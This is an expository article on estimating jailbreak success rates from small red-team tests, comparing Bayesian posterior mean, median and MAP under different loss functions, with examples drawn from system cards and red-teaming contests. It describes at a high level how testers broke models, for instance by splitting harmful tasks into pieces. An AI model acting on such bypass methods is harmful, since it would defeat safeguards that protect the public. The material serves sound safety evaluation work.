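# Reporting one jailbreak rate from few red-team trials: posterior mean, posterior median or MAP

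## From a handful of attempts to a posterior distribution

Red teaming, in AI safety, means deliberately attacking a model to learn whether an attacker could make it produce output it should refuse, such as weapon instructions or working malicious code. A technique that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Evaluators usually summarize the test with the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. This fraction needs little interpretation after many thousands of attempts, but after twenty it can be far from the rate at which the attack would succeed over many more attempts. Statisticians have more than one way to estimate that rate as a single number from the same few results.

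The three standard Bayesian estimates are the mean, median and mode of a probability distribution over the unknown rate. Each is the best one to report under a different rule for penalising errors. On a large test the three agree to several decimal places, but on a small one they can differ enough to change how safe a model looks.

The main example is a test of 20 jailbreak attempts with no successes. A second example has one success in 20 attempts. Most evaluators would publish a rate of 0% for the first and 5% for the second.

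### Attempts, judges and the raw rate

An attempt is one try at making the model produce output it should refuse, and a judge marks it as a success or a failure for the attacker. Testers define a try very differently, so a success rate means little to a reader who does not know which unit the tester counted. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that also runs red-teaming contests, an attempt in a contest is a single message from a user. Anthropic describes a much larger unit in its September 2026 system card (the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results) for Claude Fable 5.1. An automated attacker can call the target up to 400 times in one run, and can rewind the conversation and try another route when the model blocks it. Twenty such runs could involve 8,000 calls.

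Methods of judging success vary as much. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its 500 expert-written prompts its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models, used a majority vote of three judge models to re-examine every apparent success. Anthropic's automated attacker works in a sandbox where a program checks whether the attacker reached its goal, such as encrypting the victim's files.

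Even careful judges need a rule for what counts as a success. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was a case of finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that the policy also allows. Four of those ten sessions did end in an exploit, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. Depending on the rule, the number of successes is 0, 4 or 11. Judges also make mistakes, which no choice of estimate can correct. The calculations below assume that every verdict is correct.

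Suppose the evaluator has settled the unit and the rule. Let n be the number of attempts, s the number that succeeded, and p the per-attempt rate, meaning the long-run share of attempts that would succeed under the same conditions. The raw rate s/n is only an estimate of p, because language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal now and a full answer a minute later. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the quantity of interest as the probability that a judge will mark a freshly generated answer as showing the behaviour being tested. An evaluator with infinitely many answers to a prompt would know that probability exactly.

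Twenty attempts leave p quite uncertain. If p is 5%, the chance of seeing no success in 20 attempts is 0.95^20, or 36%. If p is 10%, the chance is still 12%, so about one such test in eight would record no successes.

### The binomial model and the Beta prior

The usual model for such data assumes that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that the attempts do not influence one another. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution:

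P(s successes in n attempts, given p) = C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of orders in which s successes can occur in n attempts. With no successes in 20 attempts, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^20, and with one success it gives 20 × p × (1 − p)^19. The assumptions are reasonable when a script sends the same prompt repeatedly and the model starts afresh each time, which is how Longjohn and colleagues collect their data. They fit a human attacker less well, since people learn from each refusal.

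The binomial formula gives the probability of the data for each possible p. An evaluator wants the reverse, the probability of each p given the data, and for that Bayesian statistics needs a starting point. The prior is the probability distribution that the evaluator gives to p before seeing any results. For an unknown rate the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to

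p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

with two positive numbers, a and b, that set its shape. Beta(1,1) is flat and treats all rates alike, hence its name, the uniform prior. Beta(0.5,0.5), the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and near 1. The distribution of p after the data is the posterior, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data.

For 20 attempts without a success, under the uniform prior, the calculation runs as follows.

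1. The prior density is 1 at every p between 0 and 1.
2. Multiplying it by the probability of the data gives (1 − p)^20.
3. The area under that curve between 0 and 1 is 1/21. A probability density must have area 1, so the posterior density is 21 × (1 − p)^20.
4. In the Beta formula, the exponent of p is 0, which makes a = 1, and the exponent of 1 − p is 20, which makes b = 21. The posterior is Beta(1,21).

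With one success, the product is proportional to p × (1 − p)^19. The area under that curve is 1/420, so the posterior density is 420 × p × (1 − p)^19, which is the Beta(2,20) distribution.

A Beta(a,b) prior becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s) after s successes in n attempts, so evaluators don't have to repeat the integration for new data. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. Evaluators can therefore update after every attempt, and the order of successes and failures makes no difference. Starting from Beta(1,1), one failure gives Beta(1,2), ten failures give Beta(1,11), and twenty give Beta(1,21). Longjohn and colleagues apply the same update separately to each prompt in a benchmark to get one posterior per prompt.

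An evaluator can use a posterior to assign probabilities to statements about the model. After 20 failed attempts, the probability that p exceeds 5% is 34%, and the probability that it exceeds 10% is 11%. If one of the 20 attempts succeeds instead, these probabilities rise to 72% and 36%, so the second more than triples.

Beta(1,21) is highest at zero and falls from there, while Beta(2,20) rises to a peak at 5% and then trails off slowly to the right. Neither curve is symmetric, so "the middle" of the distribution has no single meaning.

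### Loss functions and the Bayes estimate

The posterior is a whole curve, and the evaluator has to publish one number, r. A loss function is a rule that gives the cost of reporting r when the truth is p. The evaluator does not know p and so cannot compute the actual cost, but can average the cost over the posterior:

expected loss of r = ∫ L(r, p) × posterior(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1

The Bayes estimate is the value of r that makes this average as small as possible.

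Suppose the loss is squared error, (r − p)^2, and the posterior is Beta(1,21). Reporting 0% has an expected loss of about 0.0040, while reporting 4.5% has an expected loss of about 0.0019, less than half as much. An evaluator who accepts squared error should therefore not publish the observed 0% after 20 failed attempts. A different loss can reverse that advice. The table lists the three standard losses and the rate to report for each under the uniform prior.

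| Loss function | Cost of reporting r when the truth is p | Bayes estimate | 0 successes in 20 | 1 success in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The square of the distance between r and p | Posterior mean | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Absolute error | The distance between r and p | Posterior median | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| All-or-nothing error | 0 if r lies within a tiny distance of p, otherwise 1 | Posterior mode (MAP) | 0% | 5% |

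The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the value at which the posterior density is highest. Under the uniform prior it equals the raw rate, so an evaluator who publishes successes divided by attempts is reporting the MAP estimates in the bottom row, usually without having chosen a loss function.

### How testers and developers publish rates

Most published figures are raw rates, but publishers differ in what they report alongside them. Gray Swan has by far the largest counts. In its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per attempt. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also runs its own benchmarks on new releases and reports the chance of a break within one attempt. For chemical weapons misuse, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7%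 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan lists these rates without intervals. The contest as a whole had 5.7 million attempts, so neither the missing intervals nor the choice of estimate matters much there. The posterior mean and the MAP differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The binomial model is a more serious concern, because only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved a jailbreak. Skill was unevenly spread, and an interval that treated each message as an independent draw would be too narrow.

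The uniform prior puts 89% of its weight on rates above 11.4%, the rate of the weakest model in the contest. Few people who had seen the contest results would choose this prior when testing a new model one message at a time. It is a convention that makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and it pulls small-sample estimates upward.

Anthropic reports more detail, though unevenly. Its September card predates the release announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but it shows several styles of reporting. Many scores have a margin. For example, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to single harmful requests 94.67% of the time, plus or minus 0.73 points. Most perfect scores have no margin. On 300 election-related prompts that violate Anthropic's usage policy, Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, scored 99.67% with a margin of 0.66 points, while Claude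 Opus 5 scored 100% with no margin. This is consistent with one harmful answer from Mythos 5.1 and none from Opus 5. It is odd to report a margin after one failure (here, one that extends past 100%) but imply certainty after none. The working case of 0 in 20 raises the same problem with far less data, and there are better interval methods for it.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives only a percentage for Mythos 5.1, which refused 85.71% of malicious computer-use tasks. The set has 112 tasks, so one more refusal would have raised the score by almost one percentage point, and the two decimals suggest a precision that the test does not have. In a few places Anthropic supplies the counts. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, it reports one break in 1,653 runs when an older fallback model handled the request and four in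 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did. Counts are the most useful format for a Bayesian reader, who can calculate the posteriors directly, as Beta(2,1653) and Beta(5,5468) under the uniform prior, or use a different prior.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither percentage has a count or a margin of error beside it. If every answer other than a refusal counts as a success for the attacker, GPT-6 Astra's raw jailbreak rate is 8.5%, which could come from 17 successes in 200 attempts or 1,700 in 20,000. The posterior would be about ten times narrower in the second case. In the summary of the model's system card, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

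Some organisations have moved away from a plain success rate. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how far a system's share of safe responses drops under attack and sorts the results into five grades. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first.

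*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported a lower bound of $14,000 rather than an infinite cost or zero risk. An evaluator with 0 successes in 20 attempts could likewise publish an upper limit on p instead of a best guess.

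These formats are hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* calls on companies to standardise how they report the robustness of their safeguards, including how easily an attacker can bypass them.

### Why small tests persist

A test of twenty attempts is still useful even with millions of attempts on record, because the contest figures come from attempts that take little effort, and many of the questions that worry evaluators most need attempts that take much more. Someone has to know enough biology or exploit development to write a serious attack and then to tell whether the answer would work. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but the number of attempts could be far smaller. The aim was a working exploit for one of a set of sandboxed tasks, and a single attempt might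 take hundreds of requests.

Splitting results by type of harm shrinks samples further. Anthropic's new test for influence operations has sixteen scenarios, with ten conversations each. In one of Anthropic's outside tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker worked on 24 scenarios with known software vulnerabilities. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time and Mythos 5 54%, each with a margin of 14 points. With margins that wide, the six-point gap is weak evidence that the newer model is better.

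Longjohn and colleagues observe that evaluators often generate only one answer to each test case, and that repeated sampling through a developer's paid interface costs money and takes computing time. Anthropic ran each of 61 malicious coding prompts ten times, and it used eight runs per model as the standard for its 400-call attacker. Eight runs without a success would give a Beta(1,9) posterior with a mean of 10% under the uniform prior.

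Automated red-teaming can produce many attempts overall but still leave few for each combination of request, attack and model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports hundreds of thousands of attempts, using four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests against two models. If every request was tried with every attack on both models, there were 62,608 combinations, and even 600,000 attempts would average fewer than ten for each. Pooling the attempts gives a precise average across all the combinations, but a developer who wants the success rate for one request, attack and model would have only those few attempts to estimate it from.

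## Squared error and the posterior mean

Squared error, (r − p)^2, penalizes an error of ten percentage points a hundred times as much as an error of one point, and it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. The posterior mean is the best report under this loss, whatever the posterior's shape.

### Deriving the estimate

Write m for the posterior mean, which is the average of p weighted by the posterior density. The error r − p is the sum of r − m and m − p, so

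(r − p)^2 = (r − m)^2 + 2(r − m)(m − p) + (m − p)^2

Now average each term over the posterior. The term (r − m)^2 does not contain p and stays as it is. The middle term vanishes, because m − p averages to zero by the definition of m. The average of (m − p)^2 is the variance of the posterior, a measure of its spread. This leaves

expected squared error of r = (r − m)^2 + posterior variance

The evaluator cannot change the variance by choosing a different r, and (r − m)^2 is smallest, at zero, when r = m.

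For 0 successes in 20 attempts and the uniform prior, multiply the posterior density, 21 × (1 − p)^20, by p and take the area under the curve. The area under p × (1 − p)^20 is 1/462, and 21/462 is 1/22, or 4.5%. The same integration for any Beta(a,b) distribution gives a mean of a/(a + b). With a uniform prior the posterior is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), so

posterior mean = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

One success in 20 trials gives a posterior mean of 2/22, or 9.1%. The lowest expected squared error any report can achieve is the posterior variance, which nearly doubles from 0.0019 after no successes to 0.0036 after one.

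The formula is equivalent to adding two imaginary attempts to the test, one success and one failure. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) writes it as a weighted average, in which the prior mean of 1/2 has weight 2/(n + 2) and the raw rate has weight n/(n + 2). In a test of 20 attempts, the prior therefore contributes 4.5 percentage points, which is the entire estimate after 0 successes and half the estimate after 1. In a test of 2,000 attempts, it would contribute 0.05 points. The Jeffreys prior adds half a success and half a failure instead, which lowers the two estimates for 20 attempts to 2.4% and 7.1%.

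### The rule of succession

The posterior mean, m, is also the probability that the next attempt succeeds. If the evaluator knew p, that probability would be p. Since p is unknown, the evaluator averages it over the posterior, which gives m. After 20 failed attempts, the chance that the twenty-first succeeds is 1 in 22.

Because expectations add, multiplying the posterior mean by a number of further attempts gives the expected number of successes. Suppose a developer expects 10,000 attempts of the tested kind each month and wants to know how many successful jailbreaks its review team will have to handle. After 0 successes in 20 trials, the expected number is about 455, whereas a plan based on the raw rate of 0% would allow for none. After 1 success in 20, the expected number is about 909.

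Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the formula for runs of unbroken success, and John Venn named it the rule of succession in 1876, according to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026). From 1,826,213 recorded sunrises, Laplace put the chance of another at 1,826,214 in 1,826,215. This example hurt the rule's reputation somewhat, because it ignores everything people know about why the sun rises. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats a sillier example, in which the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and a man of 80 a chance of 81/82. The arithmetic is right, but the years of a life are not independent trials with a fixed probability, and we know a good deal about mortality beforehand. A red-team forecast fails in the same way if attackers learn between attempts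 or if the developer patches the model after the test.

The rule never gives a probability of exactly zero or one. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) attributes this to the continuous prior, which assigns zero probability to any single value of p, including the value at which there are no exceptions. If all n attempts fail, the estimated probability that the next one succeeds is still 1/(n + 2).

An evaluator who thinks an attack might be strictly impossible needs a different prior. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) reconstructs how the biologist J. B. S. Haldane handled this in 1932, by giving a universal law some probability of its own. Applied to jailbreaks, put half the prior probability on "this attack never works" and spread the other half evenly over all rates. The calculation for 20 failures is short:

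1. If the attack never works, 20 failures are certain. If the rate is drawn from the uniform distribution, their probability is 1/21.
2. The posterior probability that the attack can work at all is therefore (1/21) / (1 + 1/21), which is 1/22.
3. If it can work, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/22. Multiplying the two gives 1/484, or 0.2%.

The estimate is 22 times lower than Laplace's, and it falls with the square of the number of attempts. Even a 10% prior probability of "never" would lower Laplace's estimate from 4.5% to 1.4%. Haldane thought the faster decline more reasonable for scientific laws. It is harder to defend for a language model that generates text partly at random, though "never" might be nearly true when a fixed filter blocks a known prompt.

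Martin and colleagues review an objection from the philosopher Karl Popper that applies to any such forecast. If two hypotheses both predict the observed data with certainty, the data cannot change the odds between them. "The model always refuses this prompt" and "the model refuses this prompt until next month's update" both predict 20 refusals in 20 attempts today, so any preference between them has to come from the prior.

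### Other losses with the same answer

People use squared error partly out of habit. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of one meteorology journal that scored forecasts by an average error, and 58 of them used squared error. In surveys of businesses, absolute error and percentage error were usually more common. Few evaluators would have reason to accept the case for the posterior mean if it depended on believing that the harm from an error grows with its square.

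The case is broader than that. Take any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upward, and define the loss as

L(r, p) = φ(p) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(p − r)

where φ′ is the slope of φ. This is the height of the curve at the truth above the tangent line drawn at the report. Statisticians call it a Bregman loss. With φ(x) = x^2 it becomes (r − p)^2, and other choices of φ give other losses. For all of them the posterior mean is a best report. To see this, average L(r, p) over the posterior and subtract the average for a report of m. The difference is

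φ(m) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(m − r)

which is the same loss with m in the place of the truth. A convex curve never lies below its tangent, so the difference cannot be negative. Leonard Savage proved a converse in 1971, which Gneiting restates: among reasonably smooth losses, only Bregman losses have the mean as a best report for every distribution.

The most useful member of the family, apart from squared error, is the logarithmic score. Treat the published rate r as a forecast for the next attempt. The evaluator pays −ln r if the attempt succeeds and −ln(1 − r) if it fails. Since the next attempt succeeds with probability m, the expected cost is

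−m ln r − (1 − m) ln(1 − r)

Setting the slope of the expected log loss to zero also gives r = m, the posterior mean. After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, reporting 4.5% has an expected log loss of 0.185. Reporting 0% has an infinite expected loss, because it assigns zero probability to a jailbreak on the next trial, which has a 1 in 22 chance of happening.

Bregman losses can penalize underestimates and overestimates differently, but the posterior mean still minimizes the expected loss. For example, if the true rate is 5%, reporting 1% raises the expected logarithmic loss above its minimum by 3.6 times as much as reporting 9%, though both are off by four percentage points. The posterior mean may therefore suit an evaluator who worries more about understating a risk than overstating it, depending on which loss function describes that worry.

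Under a loss function outside the family, the mean can score worse than another forecast. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a forecaster who knew the process and always reported its true mean with one who always reported 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).

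### Ranking models

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose the posterior mean as the standard score for language models. Their target is a popular metric that estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and their tests use mathematics problems, where a success is a correct answer. The algebra is the same for jailbreaks. For a single test with success-or-failure outcomes and a uniform prior,

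posterior mean = 1/(n + 2) + n/(n + 2) × raw rate

If every model faces the same number of attempts, the two fractions are the same for all of them. A higher raw rate then means a higher posterior mean, so both measures rank the models in the same order. Hariri and colleagues prove this for graded answers as well, and in their experiments the curves for the two methods overlap completely.

When tests are equally long, the raw rate and the posterior mean rank models in the same order, so a developer that wants to know only which of its models is hardest to jailbreak gains nothing by switching to the posterior mean. With unequal tests, the order can change. A model with 0 successes in 8 attempts has a raw rate of 0% and a posterior mean of 10%, while one with 1 success in 20 has a raw rate of 5% and a posterior mean of 9.1%. The first model ranks as harder to jailbreak by raw rate but easier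 by posterior mean.

The amount of data limits how reliably two similar models can be ranked. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. The better model ranked higher in 83.7% of simulations with 80 trials per question, and reaching 95% took about 199 trials per question.

### The scale of the error

Squared error depends on the difference between an estimate and the true value, not on their ratio. Mozgunov, Jaki and Gasparini (2019), in *Loss Functions in Restricted Parameter Spaces and Their Bayesian Applications*, illustrate the distinction with a dispute among Florentine gentlemen in 1627 about a horse worth 100 scudi, which one man had valued at 1,000 and another at 10. A priest named Nozzolini compared differences, which makes the first man's error ten times the second's. Galileo compared ratios and held that the two valuations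 were equally extravagant. If a model's true jailbreak rate is 1%, squared error penalizes a report of 10% a hundred times as heavily as a report of 0.1%. Many readers of a safety report would judge the two errors equal, as Galileo did.

One way to rescale squared error is to divide it by p(1 − p), which is proportional to the variance of the raw rate in repeated tests. A two-percentage-point error then counts about 25 times as much when the true rate is 1% as when it is 50%. Gneiting proves that multiplying a loss by a function of the true value has the same effect on the best report as multiplying the posterior by that function. Under the uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Dividing it by p(1 − p) lowers both exponents by one, which gives a Beta(s, n − s) distribution, whose mean is s/n.

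The raw rate is a Bayes estimate under a uniform prior and a weighted squared error. After 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, it is 5%. After 0 in 20, the reweighted curve has infinite area near zero and no longer defines a distribution, but the estimate is still 0%, because reporting 0% has an expected loss of 0.05 and reporting anything higher has an infinite expected loss.

Another option is to square the error in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the step from 1% to 2% is as large as the step from 10% to 18%, and the reports of 10% and 0.1% in the jailbreak version of Galileo's problem are almost equally bad. The proof for squared error carries over, with log-odds in place of rates. The evaluator takes the posterior mean of the log-odds and converts it back to a rate. With no successes and a uniform prior, that mean is

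−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For n = 20 the sum is 3.598, and a log-odds of −3.598 corresponds to a rate of 2.7%. After 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, the estimate is 7.3%. The relative gap between this estimate and the ordinary mean remains in longer tests. After 0 jailbreaks in 2,000 trials, this estimate is 0.028% and the ordinary mean is 0.050%.

Mozgunov and colleagues wanted a loss that rules out reports of exactly 0 or 1, because an estimate of no risk can mean that nobody acts to reduce it. Squared error in log-odds does this, but they considered it awkward to compute. Their alternative is to divide the squared error by r(1 − r), using the report where the weighted loss above uses the truth. The best report then has odds equal to

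√(mean of p^2 / mean of (1 − p)^2)

with both means taken over the posterior. After 0 of 20 this gives 6.2%, which is higher than the ordinary posterior mean.

| Loss, with a uniform prior | 0 successes in 20 | 1 success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Squared error divided by p(1 − p) | 0% | 5% |
| Squared error in log-odds | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Squared error divided by r(1 − r) | 6.2% | 10.7% |

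All four are versions of squared error applied to the same posterior, so readers can't tell which number "we minimised squared error" refers to unless the evaluator also states the scale.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

One response is to look for a loss that does not depend on the scale. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (Vehtari, 2021) takes up an argument from earlier Bayesian work that a loss for scientific reporting should compare the models that two parameter values describe, regardless of how those models are parameterized. A rate of 5% and odds of 1 to 19 describe the same model of an attempt, so restating one as the other should not change the estimate.

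The usual way to compare two such models is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much information is lost when one probability distribution stands in for another. It is not symmetric. If the attempts really follow p and the evaluator describes them with r, the divergence is

D(p, r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Swapping p and r gives D(r, p), which averages over the outcomes that would occur if the reported rate were the true one.

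Only two parts of D(p, r) contain r, and together they are the expected logarithmic score. Its Bayes estimate is therefore the posterior mean, 4.5% after 0 of 20. For D(r, p), average over the posterior and set the slope with respect to r to zero. The result is

ln(r/(1 − r)) = posterior mean of ln(p/(1 − p))

which is the condition for squared error in log-odds. The estimate is 2.7%. The divergence has removed the choice of scale, but the evaluator still has to choose a direction, and the two directions lead back to two of the numbers in the table.

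Vehtari considers 0 successes in 10 attempts with the Jeffreys prior. D(p, r) gives an estimate of 4.5%, and D(r, p) gives 1.4%. A symmetric version that uses the smaller divergence gives 3.1%. José Bernardo and co-authors have advocated this compromise, but Vehtari finds no convincing justification for it. D(p, r) has a clearer purpose because it gives the single rate that best predicts new observations, which suits a reader who wants to know how often the attack will work.

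### Performance over repeated tests

The derivations above average the loss over the posterior, and so they depend on the prior. Another way to judge an estimate is to fix the true rate, imagine repeating the whole test many times, and average the loss over the results. Statisticians call this average the risk. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, give the formulas for binomial data. For squared error and 20 attempts they come to

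- raw rate: p(1 − p)/20
- posterior mean under the uniform prior: (20p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)^2)/484

The posterior mean has lower risk than the raw rate only when p lies between about 14% and 86%. At a true rate of 2%, its risk is 0.0027, nearly three times the raw rate's 0.0010. Every model in Gray Swan's November contest had a break rate below 12% per message, so the raw rate would have had the lower average squared error in a 20-message test of any of them, if the messages had behaved like independent draws.

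This is consistent with the proof that the posterior mean minimises expected squared error. The uniform prior puts 72% of its weight between 14% and 86%, where the posterior mean has lower risk than the raw rate, so an evaluator who holds that prior expects the posterior mean to have lower squared error. The comparison is a reason not to use the uniform prior for models that are hard to break. A Beta(1,19) prior, which has a mean of 5%, gives an estimate of 2.5% after 0 of 20. With this prior, the posterior mean's risk at a true rate of 2% is 0.0005, about half that of the raw rate.

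A very cautious evaluator might instead minimize the worst-case expected squared error, using the estimate (s + √n/2)/(n + √n). After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, this gives 9.1%, double the uniform-prior mean, because it limits the error at true rates near 50%, which a frontier model is unlikely to have.

Nguyen and colleagues repeat the comparison with squared error divided by p(1 − p). The raw rate then has a risk of 1/n at every true rate. Every posterior mean from a Beta prior has an unlimited worst-case risk, because its estimate is always above zero and the penalty for that grows without bound as p approaches zero. With the uniform prior and 20 attempts, the posterior mean's risk is about 5 times the raw rate's at a true rate of 1% and 42 times at 0.1%. The posterior mean does badly at these low rates because it is the Bayes estimate for plain squared error, whereas the Bayes estimate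 for the weighted loss under a uniform prior is the raw rate. The comparison shows how poorly an estimate chosen under one loss can do when judged under another.

Mozgunov and colleagues simulated a billion tests of 15 attempts at each of a range of true rates and scored the estimates by plain squared error. Their own estimate beat (s + 1)/(n + 2) for true rates between 20% and 80%, but did worse closer to 1 and closer to 0, where most jailbreak rates for well-defended models lie. Any advantage for safety work would have to come from its penalty on reports of no risk, which plain squared error does not include.

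### One number from several priors and losses

The weighted loss shows that an evaluator can exchange a prior for a loss. The expected loss that the evaluator minimises is proportional to

∫ L(r, p) × w(p) × prior(p) × P(data given p) dp

where w(p) is any weight on the loss. The weight and the prior appear only as a product, so moving a factor from one to the other leaves the best report unchanged. Dividing squared error by p(1 − p) under a uniform prior is equivalent to using plain squared error with a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). That prior is the limiting case Beta(0,0), which piles up near 0 and 1 and is not a proper distribution, since its area is infinite.

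A reader who sees only a published rate therefore can't tell which prior and loss function produced it. A rate of 5% after 1 of 20 could come from an evaluator who considers all rates equally likely but penalizes errors near zero more heavily, or from one who considers extreme rates more likely and penalizes errors the same everywhere. A rate of 2.7% after 0 of 20 could come from squared error in log-odds with a uniform prior, or from plain squared error with a Beta(0.56, 0.56) prior, which is close to Jeffreys.

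The full posterior distinguishes some of these cases. After 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, the probability that p exceeds 10% is 36% with the uniform prior. With the Beta(0,0) prior, the posterior is Beta(1,19) and the probability is 14%. The two evaluators would both publish 5%, but they would disagree considerably about how likely a serious weakness is.

Empirical Bayes chooses the prior under which the observed data were most probable. Nguyen and colleagues show that this fails for a single binomial test with a general Beta prior. After 0 successes, the data become ever more probable as the prior concentrates near zero, so no best prior exists. With at least one success and one failure, the prior concentrates around the raw rate, s/n. In both cases the estimate moves towards the raw rate, which the evaluator could have computed without a prior.

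A prior that adds information has to come from outside the test, for example from an earlier version of the model. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models, updated each at random, and used up to 16 trials per question from the old versions as prior data. When the updated models had few new trials, the old results made the ranking more accurate. As new trials accumulated, too much old data made the ranking less accurate than it was with a uniform prior.

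## Absolute error, unequal costs and the posterior median

Under absolute error, |r − p|, an error of ten percentage points counts only ten times as much as an error of one point, so large errors influence the best report less than they do under squared error. The best report is now the posterior median, the value that p is equally likely to be above or below.

### Deriving the estimate

Suppose the evaluator is about to report r and considers raising it by a tiny amount d. If the true rate is above r, the higher figure is closer to it and the error shrinks by d. If the true rate is below r, the error grows by d. The expected error therefore changes by

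d × [P(p < r) − P(p > r)]

While p is more likely to be above r than below it, the bracket is negative, so raising r reduces the expected error. This continues until the two probabilities are equal, and raising r further increases the error. The expected error is therefore smallest at that point, which is by definition the median.

Laplace proved this in 1774, in a memoir that dealt partly with how astronomers should choose a single time for an event from three conflicting observations. *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens." (1774)* (Gill, 2021) describes the two candidates he considered. The first was the instant that the true time was equally likely to precede or follow. The second, which he thought astronomers should prefer, was the instant that minimised the sum of the possible errors, each multiplied by its probability. He then showed that the two instants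 were the same. According to *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986), the memoir was the first widely read account of reasoning from data back to causes, and it covered binomial rates as well as measurement errors.

For 0 successes in 20 attempts and a uniform prior, the expected absolute error of any report r works out as

r − 1/22 + (1 − r)^22 / 11

The expected absolute error is 3.10 percentage points for the posterior median, 3.27 for the mean and 4.55 for the raw rate of 0%. Publishing the mean instead of the median therefore increases this error by only about 5%, but publishing the raw rate increases it by 47%. If the evaluator cares about squared error instead, publishing the median also adds little, raising the expected squared error about 9% above its minimum.

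Absolute error is also less sensitive than squared error to the choice of scale. Gneiting shows that the best report stays the same if the loss compares g(r) with g(p) for any increasing function g, so absolute error in log-odds selects the same median. But dividing the error by the true rate, as businesses do when they score forecasts by percentage error, changes the best report to the median of a reweighted posterior, with the density divided by p. After 1 success in 20 attempts, the reweighted curve is Beta(1,20), and its median is 3.4%, below the raw rate of 5%. After 0 in 20, the best report is 0%, because any higher figure has an infinite expected percentage error.

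### Calculating the median

With no successes and a uniform prior, the probability that p exceeds a value x is (1 − x)^(n + 1). Setting this to one half gives

posterior median = 1 − 0.5^(1/(n + 1))

For 20 attempts, the 21st root of 0.5 is 0.9675, and the median is 3.2%.

There is no such formula for most other results. Kerman (2011), in *A closed-form approximation for the median of the beta distribution*, proposed (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3) for a Beta(a,b) distribution. With a uniform prior this becomes

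posterior median ≈ (s + 2/3)/(n + 4/3)

This formula adds two thirds of an imaginary success and two thirds of an imaginary failure to the test results, whereas the posterior mean adds one of each. Kerman started from the fact that the median of a Beta distribution with 1 < a < b lies between the mode and the mean. The expression (a − d)/(a + b − 2d) gives the mean when d is 0 and the mode when d is 1, and a known result about the related gamma distribution suggested using d = 1/3 for the median.

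After 1 success in 20 attempts, the formula gives 7.8%, while the exact median, found numerically, is 7.9%. After 0 in 20, it gives 3.1%, while the exact median is 3.2%. Kerman puts the relative error below 4% when a and b are both at least 1, and below 1% when both are at least 2. Lyon (2026), in *On the median of the beta distribution*, proves that the formula always underestimates the median when a is above 1/3 and smaller than b, so it slightly understates the risk for jailbreak rates below one half.

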